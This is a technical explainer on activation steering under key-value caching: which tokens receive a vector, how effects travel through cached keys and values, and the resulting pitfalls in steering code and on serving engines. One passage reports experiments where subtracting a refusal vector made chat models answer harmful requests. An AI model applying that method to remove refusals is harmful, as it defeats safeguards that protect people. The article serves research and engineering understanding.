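# Which Tokens to Steer When a Language Model Generates Text with a Key-Value Cache

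## What are activation steering and the key-value cache?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector to its internal activations while it runs. The weights don't change, so the same model can run with or without the vector. Researchers have used steering to make models answer more truthfully, refuse more requests, flatter less and, in one well-known demonstration, talk about weddings.

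Anyone who steers a model must choose a vector, the layer and strength at which to add it, and the tokens that receive it. As the model generates text, its key-value cache stores intermediate results from every token it has already processed, and the model uses these results to produce each new token. A vector added at one token can therefore affect later tokens, even if nothing is added at those tokens.

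### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A token is a word or a fragment of one. For example, the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, keeps "weddings" whole when a space precedes it but splits the capitalised "Weddings" into "W", "edd" and "ings" (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*).

The model converts each token into a vector: a list of 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL, and of 4,096 in Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters. This vector begins the token's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write one layer's work on one token as

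hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + mₗ + Σⱼ aₗⱼ

Here hₗ is the residual stream after layer l, mₗ is the output of a small feed-forward network, and each aₗⱼ is the output of one attention head. "Activation" can mean any of these intermediate vectors, but in work on steering it usually means h.

The feed-forward network processes each token separately, and only attention heads carry information from one token to another. After the last layer, the model multiplies h by a learned matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the model uses them to pick the next token.

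### Attention

From the residual stream at each token, an attention head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To determine what token t takes from the text so far, the head compares t's query with every key up to and including t's own:

wₜᵢ = exp(qₜ · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ · kⱼ / √d)

outputₜ = Σᵢ wₜᵢ valueᵢ

Here d is the number of entries in a key, and both sums run over tokens 1 to t. The dot product q · k is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. The weights w are positive and add up to one. If a head has only two tokens to attend to, with scores of 2 and 0, its output is 88% the first token's value and 12% the second's. Raising the second score to 2 would make the split even. Changing a token's key therefore changes how much weight it gets when later tokens attend to it, and changing its value changes the vector that this weight multiplies.

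The sums stop at t because a token cannot attend to later tokens. A token's key and value therefore depend only on that token and the text before it. The model can store them because they don't change as the text grows.

### Prefill and decoding

A model writes one token at a time, and each new token has to attend to everything before it. If the model recomputed every key and value at each step, writing a 200-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt would mean running 219,900 tokens through its layers. If it saves them in a cache, it runs only 1,199, because it processes the prompt once and then each token of the answer except the last. The cache takes up memory, however. Llama 2 7B stores a key and a value for every head in every layer, which comes to 262,144 numbers per token, or about half a megabyte at 16-bit precision. The 1,000-token prompt alone takes up about half a gigabyte.

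*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) divides generation with a cache into two phases, prefill and decoding. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in a single pass and caches the keys and values of every prompt token at every layer. During decoding, it generates one token per step. At each step, the model runs only the newest token through the layers. In each layer, it adds that token's key and value to the cache and compares the token's query with all the keys stored there. The model does not need to keep the query, because no later token will use it.

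Each layer computes its keys and values from the residual stream it receives, and the cache stores these keys and values but not the stream. Adding a vector to the stream therefore changes the keys and values of later layers, and the changed versions stay in the cache.

### Adding the vector

Additive steering replaces the activation h at a chosen layer and token with

h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is the strength. A positive α makes the behaviour more likely, and a negative α makes it less likely. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, use the name "constant activation steering" for methods of this form, because α is the same at every token that receives the vector. They place most of the well-known methods in this family, including the persona vectors of Chen and colleagues from 2025.

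The usual recipe for v is a difference in means. One collects activations from text that shows the behaviour and from text that shows its opposite, averages each set, and subtracts one average from the other. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, do this with multiple-choice questions. One of their questions proposes changing the model so that it uses more slang, and asks whether it consents. They make two copies of each question, append the answer letter that matches the behaviour to one and the opposite letter to the other, and record the residual stream at that letter. The steering vector is the average difference over the dataset D:

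v = (1/|D|) Σ [a(question, matching letter) − a(question, opposite letter)]

The two copies differ only in the final letter, so most of what is unrelated to the behaviour cancels out. Averaging over hundreds of pairs also reduces noise.

Other methods find the steering direction differently. Turner and colleagues' Activation Addition takes the difference between the activations for just one pair of short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, work with the outputs of individual attention heads instead of the residual stream. For each head they select, their preferred direction runs from the mean activation on false answers to the mean on true ones.

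Steering strengths cannot be compared directly across these papers because they use different scales. Turner and colleagues multiply the raw difference, typically by less than 15. Panickssery and colleagues rescale their vectors to a common length across behaviours, then use multipliers such as 1 and 2. Li and colleagues measure α in standard deviations of the head's activations along the steering direction. A modest multiplier can still make a very large change. Turner and colleagues estimate that the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector at strength 10 is nearly ten times as long as the residual stream vector it is added to.

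### Which prediction does a steered token change?

The activation at token t predicts token t+1. Wu and colleagues write this out in *ReFT* (2024), the paper that introduced representation fine-tuning, a method that learns small edits to activations. For a prompt of n tokens, the formula is

p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁ … xₙ) = softmax(W hₙ)

where hₙ is the final-layer activation at the last prompt token and W is the learned matrix that produces the vocabulary scores. The last prompt token produces the first generated token.

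Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is", with one token per word, and the model answers "Paris, of course". The model uses the activation at "is" to choose "Paris". "Paris" has no activations to add a vector to until the next decoding step, when the model takes it as input. The model has already chosen the word by then, so steering at "Paris" can change only what comes after it.

Steering the first word of an answer means steering the last prompt token, which the model processes during prefill. Adding the vector only during decoding does not affect that first word, which may be the whole answer to a yes-or-no question. In a chat model, the last prompt token is usually a formatting token that marks the start of the assistant's turn, so a vector added there is not applied to any word the user wrote. The final token of an answer never receives a vector, because the model stops before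 processing it as input.

### Where well-known methods add it

*ReFT* defines an intervention by the function applied to the activation, the token positions where it acts, and the layer. Early steering methods differed in all three, and together they cover most of the options for token position.

Activation Addition, from 2023, adds vectors at the first tokens of the user's prompt and none at generated tokens. Turner and colleagues take the difference in activations between a pair of prompts at every token, which gives one vector per token, and add these vectors in order from the start of the user's prompt. For "Anger" and "Calm", there are three vectors. The first is zero because both texts open with the same marker token, so in effect the method steers only the two tokens after the marker.

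Representation fine-tuning also acts only on prompt tokens, but it edits a fixed number at the start and a fixed number at the end. When tuning the method for instruction following, Wu and colleagues tried between one and seven tokens at each end and settled on five. Their edit is a learned function of h, not a fixed vector, so it is not additive steering in the strict sense. Because it acts only on the prompt, it adds computing time only while the model first fills the cache.

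A function vector represents a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Todd and colleagues build one by averaging the outputs of a few influential attention heads over prompts that demonstrate the task, and summing those averages. In their main tests, they add the vector only at the last prompt token. When they let the model continue an ordinary sentence for several tokens, they also add it at every token after the prompt.

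Panickssery and colleagues add their vector at every token after the user's prompt. They describe these as the tokens of the generated text. Taken literally, this means they don't steer the first word of the answer. But in a figure caption they write "after the instruction", which could include the formatting tokens between the user's last word and the answer.

Li and colleagues apply their shift at each next-token prediction. They also note that a constant shift can be added to the model's bias terms, which are fixed numbers that a layer adds to its output. A bias affects every token that passes through the layer, including prompt tokens, so this version steers the entire sequence.

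In more recent work, Heyman and Vandeputte compute a separate steering strength for each token from that token's activation. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) instead changes the stored keys and values at a target token once, after prefill, without changing activations during the forward pass.

| Choice | What it changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only steering | Some or all prompt tokens, no generated token | Turner and colleagues: first few prompt tokens; *ReFT*: first few and last few |
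| Start-only steering | The last prompt token, sometimes the next few tokens | Todd and colleagues, main tests |
| Continuous steering | Every generated token | Panickssery and colleagues; Todd and colleagues in ordinary sentences, with the last prompt token as well |
| Full-sequence steering | Every prompt token and every generated token | Li and colleagues, with the shift in the bias terms |
| Token-selective steering | Whichever tokens a rule picks, or each token by a different amount | Heyman and Vandeputte |
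| Cache editing | Stored keys or values, no activations | *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* |

Second-hand descriptions of these choices are often unreliable. Panickssery and colleagues describe Activation Addition as acting on the first token position, and an appendix to *ReFT* describes it as acting on all positions. Both differ from Turner and colleagues' own description, in which they add a run of vectors starting at the first token. Papers also apply contrastive activation addition to different tokens. Panickssery and colleagues added the vector only to tokens after the prompt, while *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) uses the same method name but adds the vector at every token position. Anyone comparing results from two such papers has to check which tokens received the vector, because the name specifies only how to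 compute it.

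## How does a change at one token reach later tokens?

Suppose someone adds a steering vector to one token, at the output of layer L, and changes nothing else. The vector can affect later text by three routes.

The direct route stays within the steered token's position. Every layer above L processes the altered residual stream there, and the model predicts the next token from the result.

In the cache route, the token stores altered keys and values in every layer above L, and later tokens use them whenever they attend to that token. In Llama 2 7B, adding a vector at the output of layer 13 changes the token's keys and values in 19 of the 32 layers. Those in layers 1 to 13 stay the same because the model computed them before the addition.

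The text route begins when the vector changes which token the model picks. That token becomes the next input and passes through every layer, so it can change keys and values even at or below L. In one example from *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steer only the last prompt token, and the model writes "Sorry" and goes on to refuse. An unsteered model might well continue the same way after "Sorry", but the altered keys and values in the cache could also explain the refusal, and the experiments do not separate the two explanations.

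Adding a vector once can have a large effect on later tokens. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) describes optimising a vector so that adding it at one layer and one time step makes the model write a chosen sequence word for word.

### Why a token in the middle of the prompt depends on the cache

In the prompt "The capital of France is", adding the vector at "capital" directly changes the model's prediction of the next word, but that prediction goes unused because the prompt already contains "of". The vector can affect the answer only if a later token attends to "capital" in a layer above L, because attention is the only link between tokens, as Torop, Masoomi and colleagues note in *DISCO* (2025).

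A vector added at "capital" after the last layer has no effect on the answer, because no attention remains to carry it to later tokens. The same vector added at "is" can still change the first word of the answer.

The effect can also pass through unsteered tokens. If "France" attends to "capital" in layer L+1, its residual stream changes, and so do its keys and values from layer L+2 upwards. Generated tokens can then pick up part of the effect by attending to "France".

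Experiments have traced how a change at one token reaches later tokens through the cache. *What's the plan?* (2026) steers the rhymes of Google's Gemma-2 9B by adding a vector near the end of a line of verse. Attention heads in layers 30 and 31 pick up the vector, and they attend to both the line's last word and the line break after it.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write a letter for the current state after each one. They then edited the activation at one of these letters to encode a different state. They left the letter itself unchanged, so the edit couldn't affect later tokens through the text. The model computed the next state from the edited value 80% of the time under one set of move rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for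 control edits.

The edit was at layer 12. Under the first set of rules, blocking a single attention connection in layer 22, from the edited token to the point where the model predicts the next state, removed 94% of the effect. Under the second set, no single connection accounted for more than 24%, and blocking four together removed about 69%. So even in very similar tasks, the effect can travel through the cache by one attention connection or by several overlapping ones.

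### What one attention head passes on

We can calculate the size of the effect for a single attention head. Let r be the steering vector and λ its strength. The head computes token i's value as vᵢ = W_V hᵢ, where hᵢ is the token's activation and W_V is a learned matrix. As before, a later token receives the weighted sum Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ.

Now add λr to the activation of every token in a set S. Each of their values becomes W_V(hᵢ + λr), which equals vᵢ + λW_V r. If the attention weights stay fixed, the later token receives

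new output = Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ + λW_V r · (total weight on S)

The head's output moves by the vector λW_V r, multiplied by the share of attention that falls on the steered tokens.

Suppose a head attends to tokens A, B and C with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their values are the single numbers 1, 2 and 4. The head's output is 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.6. Let λ be 2 and W_V r be 1.5, so that steering a token raises its value by 3. Steering B raises the output by 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, and steering B and C raises it by 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Steering all three raises it by 3 whatever the individual weights are, because the weights add up to one.

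Getting the same shift of 3 from C alone would require λ = 20. Zhu and Zhu use this relation to derive a general rule for the trade-off between steered positions and strength. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) uses strengths of up to 3 when steering all tokens, but up to 50 or 80 when steering only the last prompt token.

### When the keys move too

In a real model the weights don't stay fixed, because the vector also changes the keys. The key of a steered token moves by λW_K r, where W_K is the matrix that produces keys. Its score against a later token's query q therefore changes by

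δ = λ q · W_K r / √d

and the total weight on the steered tokens goes from w to

w e^δ / (1 − w + w e^δ)

A positive δ draws attention towards the steered tokens and away from everything else. A negative δ does the reverse, and then the altered values count for less. In the example, a δ of 0.69 doubles B's weight before the softmax rescales the weights to add up to one, and a δ of −0.69 halves it:

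| Case | Weights on A, B and C | Head's output |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 1.60 |
| B steered, weights fixed | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 2.50 |
| B steered, δ = 0.69 | 0.46, 0.46, 0.08 | 3.08 |
| B steered, δ = −0.69 | 0.71, 0.18, 0.12 | 2.06 |

B's value is 5 in all three steered cases. The differences between them come entirely from its key.

Adding the same vector to every token the head can attend to changes every score by the same δ, which the softmax cancels. Torop and colleagues prove this and conclude that adding one vector to all the keys is useless for steering. By contrast, adding λW_Q r to the later token's query, where W_Q is the matrix that produces queries, changes its score with token i by λ(W_Q r) · kᵢ/√d. This amount differs from one token to the next, so the attention weights can change.

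The choice of tokens to steer therefore affects how attention shifts. In the first layer above L, steering only the prompt, at every token, changes how much of the answer's attention goes to the prompt, but not how that attention is divided among the prompt's tokens. With full-sequence steering, the key shifts cancel and the query shift redistributes attention among all the tokens. Continuous steering shifts the queries of generated tokens and the keys of previously generated tokens, but not the prompt's keys.

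Because keys and values can change separately, steering one token can have the same effect as adding a word to the prompt. Zhu and Zhu prove this for a single attention head. The steered token must receive the combined attention weight of itself and the missing word, and its value must become the weighted average of their two values. A suitable steering vector exists whenever some direction changes the token's attention score without changing its value. The proof constructs a vector for one particular query, and the match can fail for other queries.

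### What the algebra leaves out

Before a layer computes keys and values, it normalises the residual stream, which in most recent models means dividing it by its root-mean-square size. Adding a long steering vector therefore also shrinks the token's original content. If the vector is ten times as long as the stream and perpendicular to it, the original content shrinks to about a tenth of its size. Doubling the steering strength then barely increases the vector's share of the value. The divisor also differs between tokens, so adding the same vector to every token shifts their keys by different amounts, and these shifts no longer cancel exactly.

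Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, redo the derivation with normalisation included. The vector still shifts a head's output in one fixed direction, but the size of the shift depends on the text.

Many models, including Llama, also rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Adding the same vector to two keys can then change their scores by different amounts, so the cancellation fails too. Torop and colleagues leave rotation out of their proof and write that including it requires only minor modifications. The rotation doesn't apply to values, so the result for fixed attention weights still holds.

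The formula covers only heads in layer L+1. In higher layers, the steered token's stream contains λr plus everything the layers in between have computed from it. The later token's stream has also changed, which changes the queries, keys and values computed from it in those layers.

The fixed-weight formula is still a useful guide. Zhu and Zhu tested it in OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They steered a single token at different strengths, and the strength predicted by the formula came closest to reproducing the head outputs from steering 128 tokens.

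### Do values or attention weights carry the effect?

Cheng and colleagues tested this for refusal. They built difference-in-means vectors for three small chat models and applied them at one layer to every prompt and generated token. Subtracting the vector made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

To freeze attention, they ran the model twice at each decoding step. They saved the attention weights from a first pass without steering, then ran a second pass with steering and replaced its attention weights in every layer with the saved ones before picking the next token. They froze the values in the same way. In another test, they subtracted the steering vector from the input to the value computation, after normalisation. In a further test, they subtracted it from the input to the feed-forward networks.

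The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model answered under steering. Without steering, the share was 4% or less. The last column averages the loss over these requests and 100 harmless requests that the vector was meant to make the models refuse.

| What the researchers blocked | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B | Average loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
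| Nothing | 80% | 85% | 83% | – |
| Changes to attention weights | 74% | 70% | 70% | 8.83 |
| Changes to values | 6% | 25% | 33% | 64.00 |
| The vector's direct effect on values | 20% | 47% | 37% | 47.00 |
| The vector's direct effect on feed-forward networks | 57% | 9% | 50% | 45.17 |

Refusal steering in these models depends far more on values than on attention weights. The losses add up to well over 100 points because the paths overlap. A change in a value can alter what a feed-forward network does next, and a change in a feed-forward network's output can alter later values. When Llama answered harmful requests, it depended more on the feed-forward networks than on the direct effect on values.

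The result is weaker evidence about steering only some tokens, because Cheng and colleagues steered every token. Key shifts largely cancel in that case, so the experiment could reveal little about their effect. Freezing the values also blocks the effect of steering through each token's attention to itself, as well as its effect on later tokens. The unsteered pass was run on text that the model had already written under steering, so attention could still respond to the changed words. The study covers one behaviour and one layer per model, and Cheng and colleagues say that some of the findings may be unique to refusal.

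Other work shows that changing attention weights alone can affect a model's output. Torop and colleagues added vectors only to queries, which changes how much attention each token gets but does not change any values in that layer. On multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 72.0% to 84.4%, while steering only values raised it to 79.0%. When the model wrote its own answers, steering values worked better, with 83.1% of answers both true and informative, compared with 65.8% when steering queries and 46.1% without steering. Torop and colleagues suggest that steering queries works well on multiple choice because the right answer is already in the prompt and the model only has to attend to it. By the same logic, *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* scales stored keys but not values to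 make a model follow an instruction already in its prompt.

### Does redirected attention cause the loss of other abilities?

A steering vector can have its intended effect and still make the model worse at other things. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, trace much of this loss to redirected attention. In contexts of about 250 tokens, they found that fewer than 30 tokens, which they call focus tokens, typically received 80% of a head's attention. Steering tends to move attention away from these tokens and towards less important ones.

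One maths problem gave the cost of a pizza delivery as $15 and asked for the total with a tip. When steered towards power-seeking, the model replied that the cost of the pizza was not provided. On 100 such problems, it wrongly claimed that information was missing in 11% of its answers, and never did so without steering.

Their remedy is called Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections, or SKOP. It relies on the fact that only differences between scores affect attention. If r_q is the vector added to the query, the gap between the scores of a focus token a and another token b changes by

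λ r_q · (kₐ − k_b) / √d

A vector perpendicular to kₐ − k_b does not change that gap. Luo and colleagues run the unsteered model on 4,000 examples of ordinary tasks and collect the differences between the keys of focus tokens and those of other tokens. They find the few directions that account for 90% of these differences (measured by squared size) and remove those directions from the steering vector. They use the modified vector only in the 20% of heads where steering disturbs the gaps most, and the original vector in the rest.

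For Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary query steering cut accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 75.2% to 22.5%. With SKOP, accuracy was 66.6% and the steering was nearly as strong. The model was also better at finding a fact hidden in a long text with SKOP than with ordinary query steering. At 16,000 tokens, it succeeded 97.8% of the time without steering, 72.6% with ordinary query steering and 88.2% with SKOP.

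Another test, using only the heads most at risk, compared the part of the vector that SKOP keeps with the part it removes. The part it keeps produced 88% of the full vector's gain in truthfulness and 21% of its capability loss, while the part it removes produced 20% of the gain and 63% of the loss. Query steering works only by redirecting attention, so some redirection has to remain. When Luo and colleagues tried to remove all of it, they also lost most of the steering effect.

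The two sets of results are compatible, and values may carry the wanted effect while redirected attention does much of the damage. This is plausible but untested for the usual method of steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream. Cheng and colleagues measured whether the model refused, but did not test whether freezing attention preserved its other abilities. Luo and colleagues measured those abilities, but under a form of steering that leaves values unchanged in the layer where it acts. Their abstract for ICML, a machine learning conference, makes the claim about activation steering in general, but the full paper limits it to query steering and leaves the residual stream to future work.

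Some of Luo and colleagues' results also suggest that changes in attention cause only part of the damage. Adding vectors to the outputs of attention heads, which doesn't alter the attention weights in the same layer, still cut maths accuracy to 20.6%, while adding them to the residual stream cut it to 14.0%. Luo and colleagues chose each method's strength to maximise steering, so these figures don't compare the methods at equal strength, and steering many layers at once can redirect attention in later layers. Even so, the results make it hard to attribute all of the damage to queries and keys.

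Torop and colleagues report a result consistent with this. They raised the strength until about 3% of answers became ungrammatical or incoherent, and the multiplier at that point was three to eight times as large for queries as for values. Fluency and reasoning may fail for different reasons, since a model that overlooks the price of a pizza can still write good sentences.

A direct test would be to repeat the frozen-attention experiment on a model steered through its residual stream, and measure its maths and retrieval as well as its refusals. If redirected attention causes most of the damage to maths and retrieval, freezing attention should restore both without weakening the steering much.

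### Adding the vector at one layer and subtracting it at another

A vector added at layer L stays in the token's residual stream as later layers add their own outputs. Those layers might quickly compute something else from it, such as an internal record of the task, after which the vector itself would no longer matter. Shih and colleagues tested this with function vectors in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on word tasks such as translating from English to Spanish. They added the vector at the last prompt token, then subtracted it from the same token at a later layer, leaving in place everything the layers in between had computed from it.

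Early subtraction eliminated the task-specific effect in all 14 cases. Much of the effect survived only when subtraction was delayed until layers 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen, or layers 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama. By then, other vectors of the same kind had also begun to affect the answer, so even this survival is poor evidence of a lasting record of the task.

The effect thus depended on the vector staying in the stream through much of the network. In the two settings that Shih and colleagues examined most closely, the vectors were also 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the model's activations on prompts that demonstrated the task correctly and its activations on prompts with shuffled answers. When scaled down to that typical length, the vectors had almost no effect.

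This test measures whether an effect persists across layers at a single token (the direct route), not whether it persists across tokens. An effect can persist in one way but not the other. Subtracting the vector at a higher layer doesn't change the keys and values that the layers in between have already computed from the altered stream. Those stay in the cache, where later tokens can attend to them. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* initially uses only the cache route, because it edits the cache, not the activations.

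## What does caching change about how steering code behaves?

Steering code usually adds the vector in a hook, a function that runs each time a chosen layer runs. The hook receives the layer's output as an array with one row per token, changes it and passes it on. With a cache, the number of rows depends on the phase. *Caching*, part of the documentation for Hugging Face's Transformers library, shows this in a short generation loop.

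In the earlier example of a 1,000-token prompt and a 200-token answer, the hook runs once on 1,000 rows during prefill and then 199 times on one row each time. Without a cache, it runs 200 times, on 1,000 rows the first time and 1,199 the last.

### Choosing tokens by position

To steer particular tokens, the hook has to keep count of how many the model has already processed. In this sketch, positions start at 0 and the prompt has P tokens:

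```
start = 0                      # reset before each new prompt

def hook(h):                   # h: batch x tokens x width
    n = number of tokens in h
    pos = start, start + 1, ..., start + n - 1

    chosen = (pos < P)         # prompt only
    # chosen = (pos >= P)      # generated tokens only
    # chosen = (pos == 5)      # one absolute position

    h[:, chosen] += alpha * v
    if using_cache: start += n
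    return h
```

Much steering code skips the counting and indexes the array directly. The same line can then steer different tokens in each phase:

| Code | Prefill | Decoding with a cache | Later steps without a cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| `h[:, -1]` | Last prompt token | Every generated token, in turn | Newest token only |
| `h[:, 0]` | First prompt token | Every generated token, in turn | First prompt token |
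| `h[:, 5]` | Sixth prompt token | Error, because there is only one row | Sixth prompt token |

The error in the last row is visible, but replacing that index with the slice `h[:, 5:6]` selects nothing during decoding and raises no error. Indexing with `h[:, 0]` is worse, because code meant to steer only the first prompt token also steers the whole answer.

Code that adds a steering vector to `h[:, -1]` implements a different method depending on whether generation uses a cache. With a cache, each steered token keeps its altered keys and values, so steered tokens accumulate as the model generates text. Without a cache, the model recomputes all earlier tokens unsteered at every step, so only the newest token is steered.

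NNsight, a library for reading and changing activations, lets the user select generation steps by number. Step 0 is prefill, so code restricted to it steers the prompt, and code restricted to later steps steers generated tokens. Naming the steps explicitly is safer, because the examples in the library's guide are inconsistent about whether plain code inside a generation block applies to every step or only the first. Wu (2024), *Introduction to pyvene*, the tutorial for a library from Stanford, also includes additive steering. Logging which calls receive the vector is useful there too.

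### Padding and offsets

Prompts in a batch often differ in length, so software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. Suppose one prompt has six tokens and another has four. If the padding goes on the left, index 2 is the third token of the longer prompt and the first real token of the shorter one. If it goes on the right, index −1 is a padding token in the shorter prompt. To find a token's position in its prompt, the hook should subtract the number of left padding tokens in that row from the index. It can count them from the attention mask, which marks the real tokens.

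Library counters don't always exclude padding. In the documentation for a release candidate of Transformers 5.0, Hugging Face describes a counter, `cache_position`, that includes it. If the cache holds ten entries, the next position is 10, however many are padding. The current page no longer mentions the counter.

Chat models add another offset because the chat template puts formatting tokens, and sometimes a system prompt, before the user's first word. Position 5 may therefore not be in the user's message.

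### Hooks on a serving engine

vLLM, an open-source engine for serving models to many users at once, breaks more of these assumptions. It combines tokens from several requests in one forward pass, so the last row belongs to whichever request happens to come last. Cooney's *vLLM-lens*, a plug-in published from a UK government repository, looks up where each request begins and applies a vector only to that request's rows.

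A server can also split a long prompt across several passes. In an example from AWS's *How to use vLLM Neuron features in your deployment*, a server processes a prompt of about 32,000 tokens in four passes of 8,192. A hook that steers the last token of every pass would steer three tokens in the middle of that prompt. Code often treats any call with a single row as decoding, but this fails when the last pass over a prompt contains only one token, or when prefill and decoding share a batch, which standard vLLM allows.

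*EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by adding the current phase and each token's identity to vLLM's internal records. A rule can then select tokens by phase, position or identity. The paper's sample code adds three vectors at layer 20 whenever the model processes a blank line it has generated.

A correct hook can fail to run when vLLM replays a recorded sequence of GPU operations to save time. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *vLLM Hook v1* that ordinary PyTorch hooks run only in eager mode, where Python launches each operation separately. vLLM has no built-in way to modify activations, so they wrote a plug-in that makes steering part of the recorded sequence. The EasySteer sample code turns on eager mode.

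### Switching the vector on or off midway

If a fixed rule decides which positions receive the steering vector, generation gives the same result with or without a cache, up to rounding, because recomputing the earlier tokens under that rule reproduces their keys and values. When two words have nearly equal scores, rounding can change which one is chosen, and the texts then diverge. Comparing the scores at one step is therefore a better check than comparing whole answers.

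The equivalence fails when the setting changes over time. Take a prompt of three tokens and an answer that has reached three more. The model processes tokens 1 to 3 in pass 1, token 4 in pass 2, token 5 in pass 3 and token 6 in pass 4. As in the earlier example of a single attention head, steering a token raises its value by 3. Suppose that in pass 4 the head spreads its attention evenly over all six tokens, and that the keys don't change. The table shows which tokens are in a steered state during pass 4, and how far they shift the head's output:

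| Rule | With a cache | Without a cache |
|---|---|---|
| Always steer tokens 1 to 4, and no others | Tokens 1–4, shift of 2 | Tokens 1–4, shift of 2 |
| On in passes 1 and 2, then off | Tokens 1–4, shift of 2 | None, shift of 0 |
| Off in passes 1 and 2, then on | Tokens 5–6, shift of 1 | Tokens 1–6, shift of 3 |

With a cache, each token keeps the steering setting that was active when the model processed it, whereas without a cache, every token gets the current setting at every pass. In the second row, switching steering off therefore removes all of it from the model's internal state, and it can affect later text only through tokens 4 and 5, which the model picked under steering. An experiment on how long steering lasts after it stops would measure only the influence of those steered word choices if it ran without a cache. To reproduce the cached result, the uncached code would have to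 record which tokens it had steered and steer them again at every pass.

The same thing happens between turns of a conversation. Suppose a user steers the first turn and switches the vector off for the second. If the application keeps the cache, the model answers the second question while attending to steered keys and values from the first turn. If the application discards the cache and sends the transcript again, the model recomputes the first turn without the vector. Discarding the cache would also erase any edit made directly to it, as in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*.

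On a shared server, the user may not know which case applies. vLLM keeps the cached blocks of a finished request until it needs the memory, and it discards a request's last blocks first. Depending on how busy the server is, the second turn might therefore reuse all of the steered first turn, only its opening, or none of it.

### Prefix caching

Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long system prompt. With prefix caching, a server stores the keys and values for that text and reuses them for later requests, including those of other users. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* states that this doesn't change the model's outputs. That holds as long as the tokens alone determine the keys and values, but with steering, the same tokens can produce different keys and values.

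vLLM divides the cache into blocks of, for example, 16 tokens and stores only full blocks. It finds them again by a hash, a short code that it computes from the block's tokens, the hash of the previous block and a few extras. The documentation lists three examples of extras: the identifier of a LoRA adapter (a small trained change to the weights), the hash of an image and an optional string called a salt. It doesn't list steering vectors. If a plug-in adds a vector without changing the hash, vLLM cannot distinguish a steered block from an unsteered one.

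If the steered request comes first, a later unsteered request with the same prompt reads steered keys and values from the cache. Running each prompt with the steering vector and then without it can therefore contaminate the unsteered baseline.

If the unsteered request comes first, the steered one skips prefill for the stored blocks, so the hook doesn't run on those tokens. In one logged vLLM request, 128 of 139 prompt tokens came from the cache, so prompt-only steering would reach only the other 11. Start-only steering would still work, because the model always processes the last prompt token to choose the first word. Continuous steering doesn't alter the prompt, but the blocks it does alter can be reused when the next turn's prompt includes the answer.

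The risk is greatest on servers that mix steered and unsteered requests. vLLM-lens and vLLM Hook both allow a different vector for each request. The EasySteer paper doesn't discuss prefix caching, so EasySteer users should test for the problem or turn prefix caching off.

Salts are a way to keep prefix caching on while steering. vLLM introduced them for privacy, so that one customer cannot infer another's prompts from response times. The salt is included in the hash of the first block, and every later block's hash depends on the first. Using a different salt for each combination of vector, layer, strength and token rule should therefore keep the stored states separate. The server then has to process and store the prompt once for each combination, even the part before the first steered token.

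In *Activated LoRA*, vLLM contributor tdoublep (2025) proposed a finer rule for adapters that start partway through a text. The hash would account for the starting point, so everything before it could still share the base model's blocks. In tests posted with the proposal, calling such an adapter on a 65,000-token prompt was up to 58 times as fast as calling an ordinary one. The same design would also suit a steering vector that starts at the last prompt token. vLLM's maintainers declined the proposal in October 2025, after a reviewer argued that the project could probably support only commonly used features. The proposal was closed in February 2026.

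### What a steering prompt costs compared with a vector

An instruction in the prompt can often do the same job as a vector, and papers commonly recommend vectors as the cheaper option. Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, argues that the saving is too small to matter in long contexts. Wu's percentages assume that a layer stores 128 numbers per token, which is the size of a single attention head's key and value. Llama 2 7B stores 8,192. With its real dimensions and a total context of 4,096 tokens, the comparison comes out like this:

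| Cost | 100-token instruction | One vector at one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Memory at 16-bit precision | 52 megabytes | 8 kilobytes |
| Memory as a share of the full cache | 2.4% | 0.0004% |
| Extra arithmetic per generated token | 52 million operations | 8,192 operations |
| Arithmetic as a share of the step | 0.3% | 0.00005% |

The instruction adds arithmetic because the model attends to 100 more tokens in every layer. Processing the instruction during prefill also takes about 1.4 trillion operations, but prefix caching lets later requests skip this step. The vector takes up 6,400 times less memory, but Wu's main point still holds after the correction, since an overhead of 2.4% or 0.3% rarely matters. Wu thinks a better reason to steer is its resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to override its instructions.

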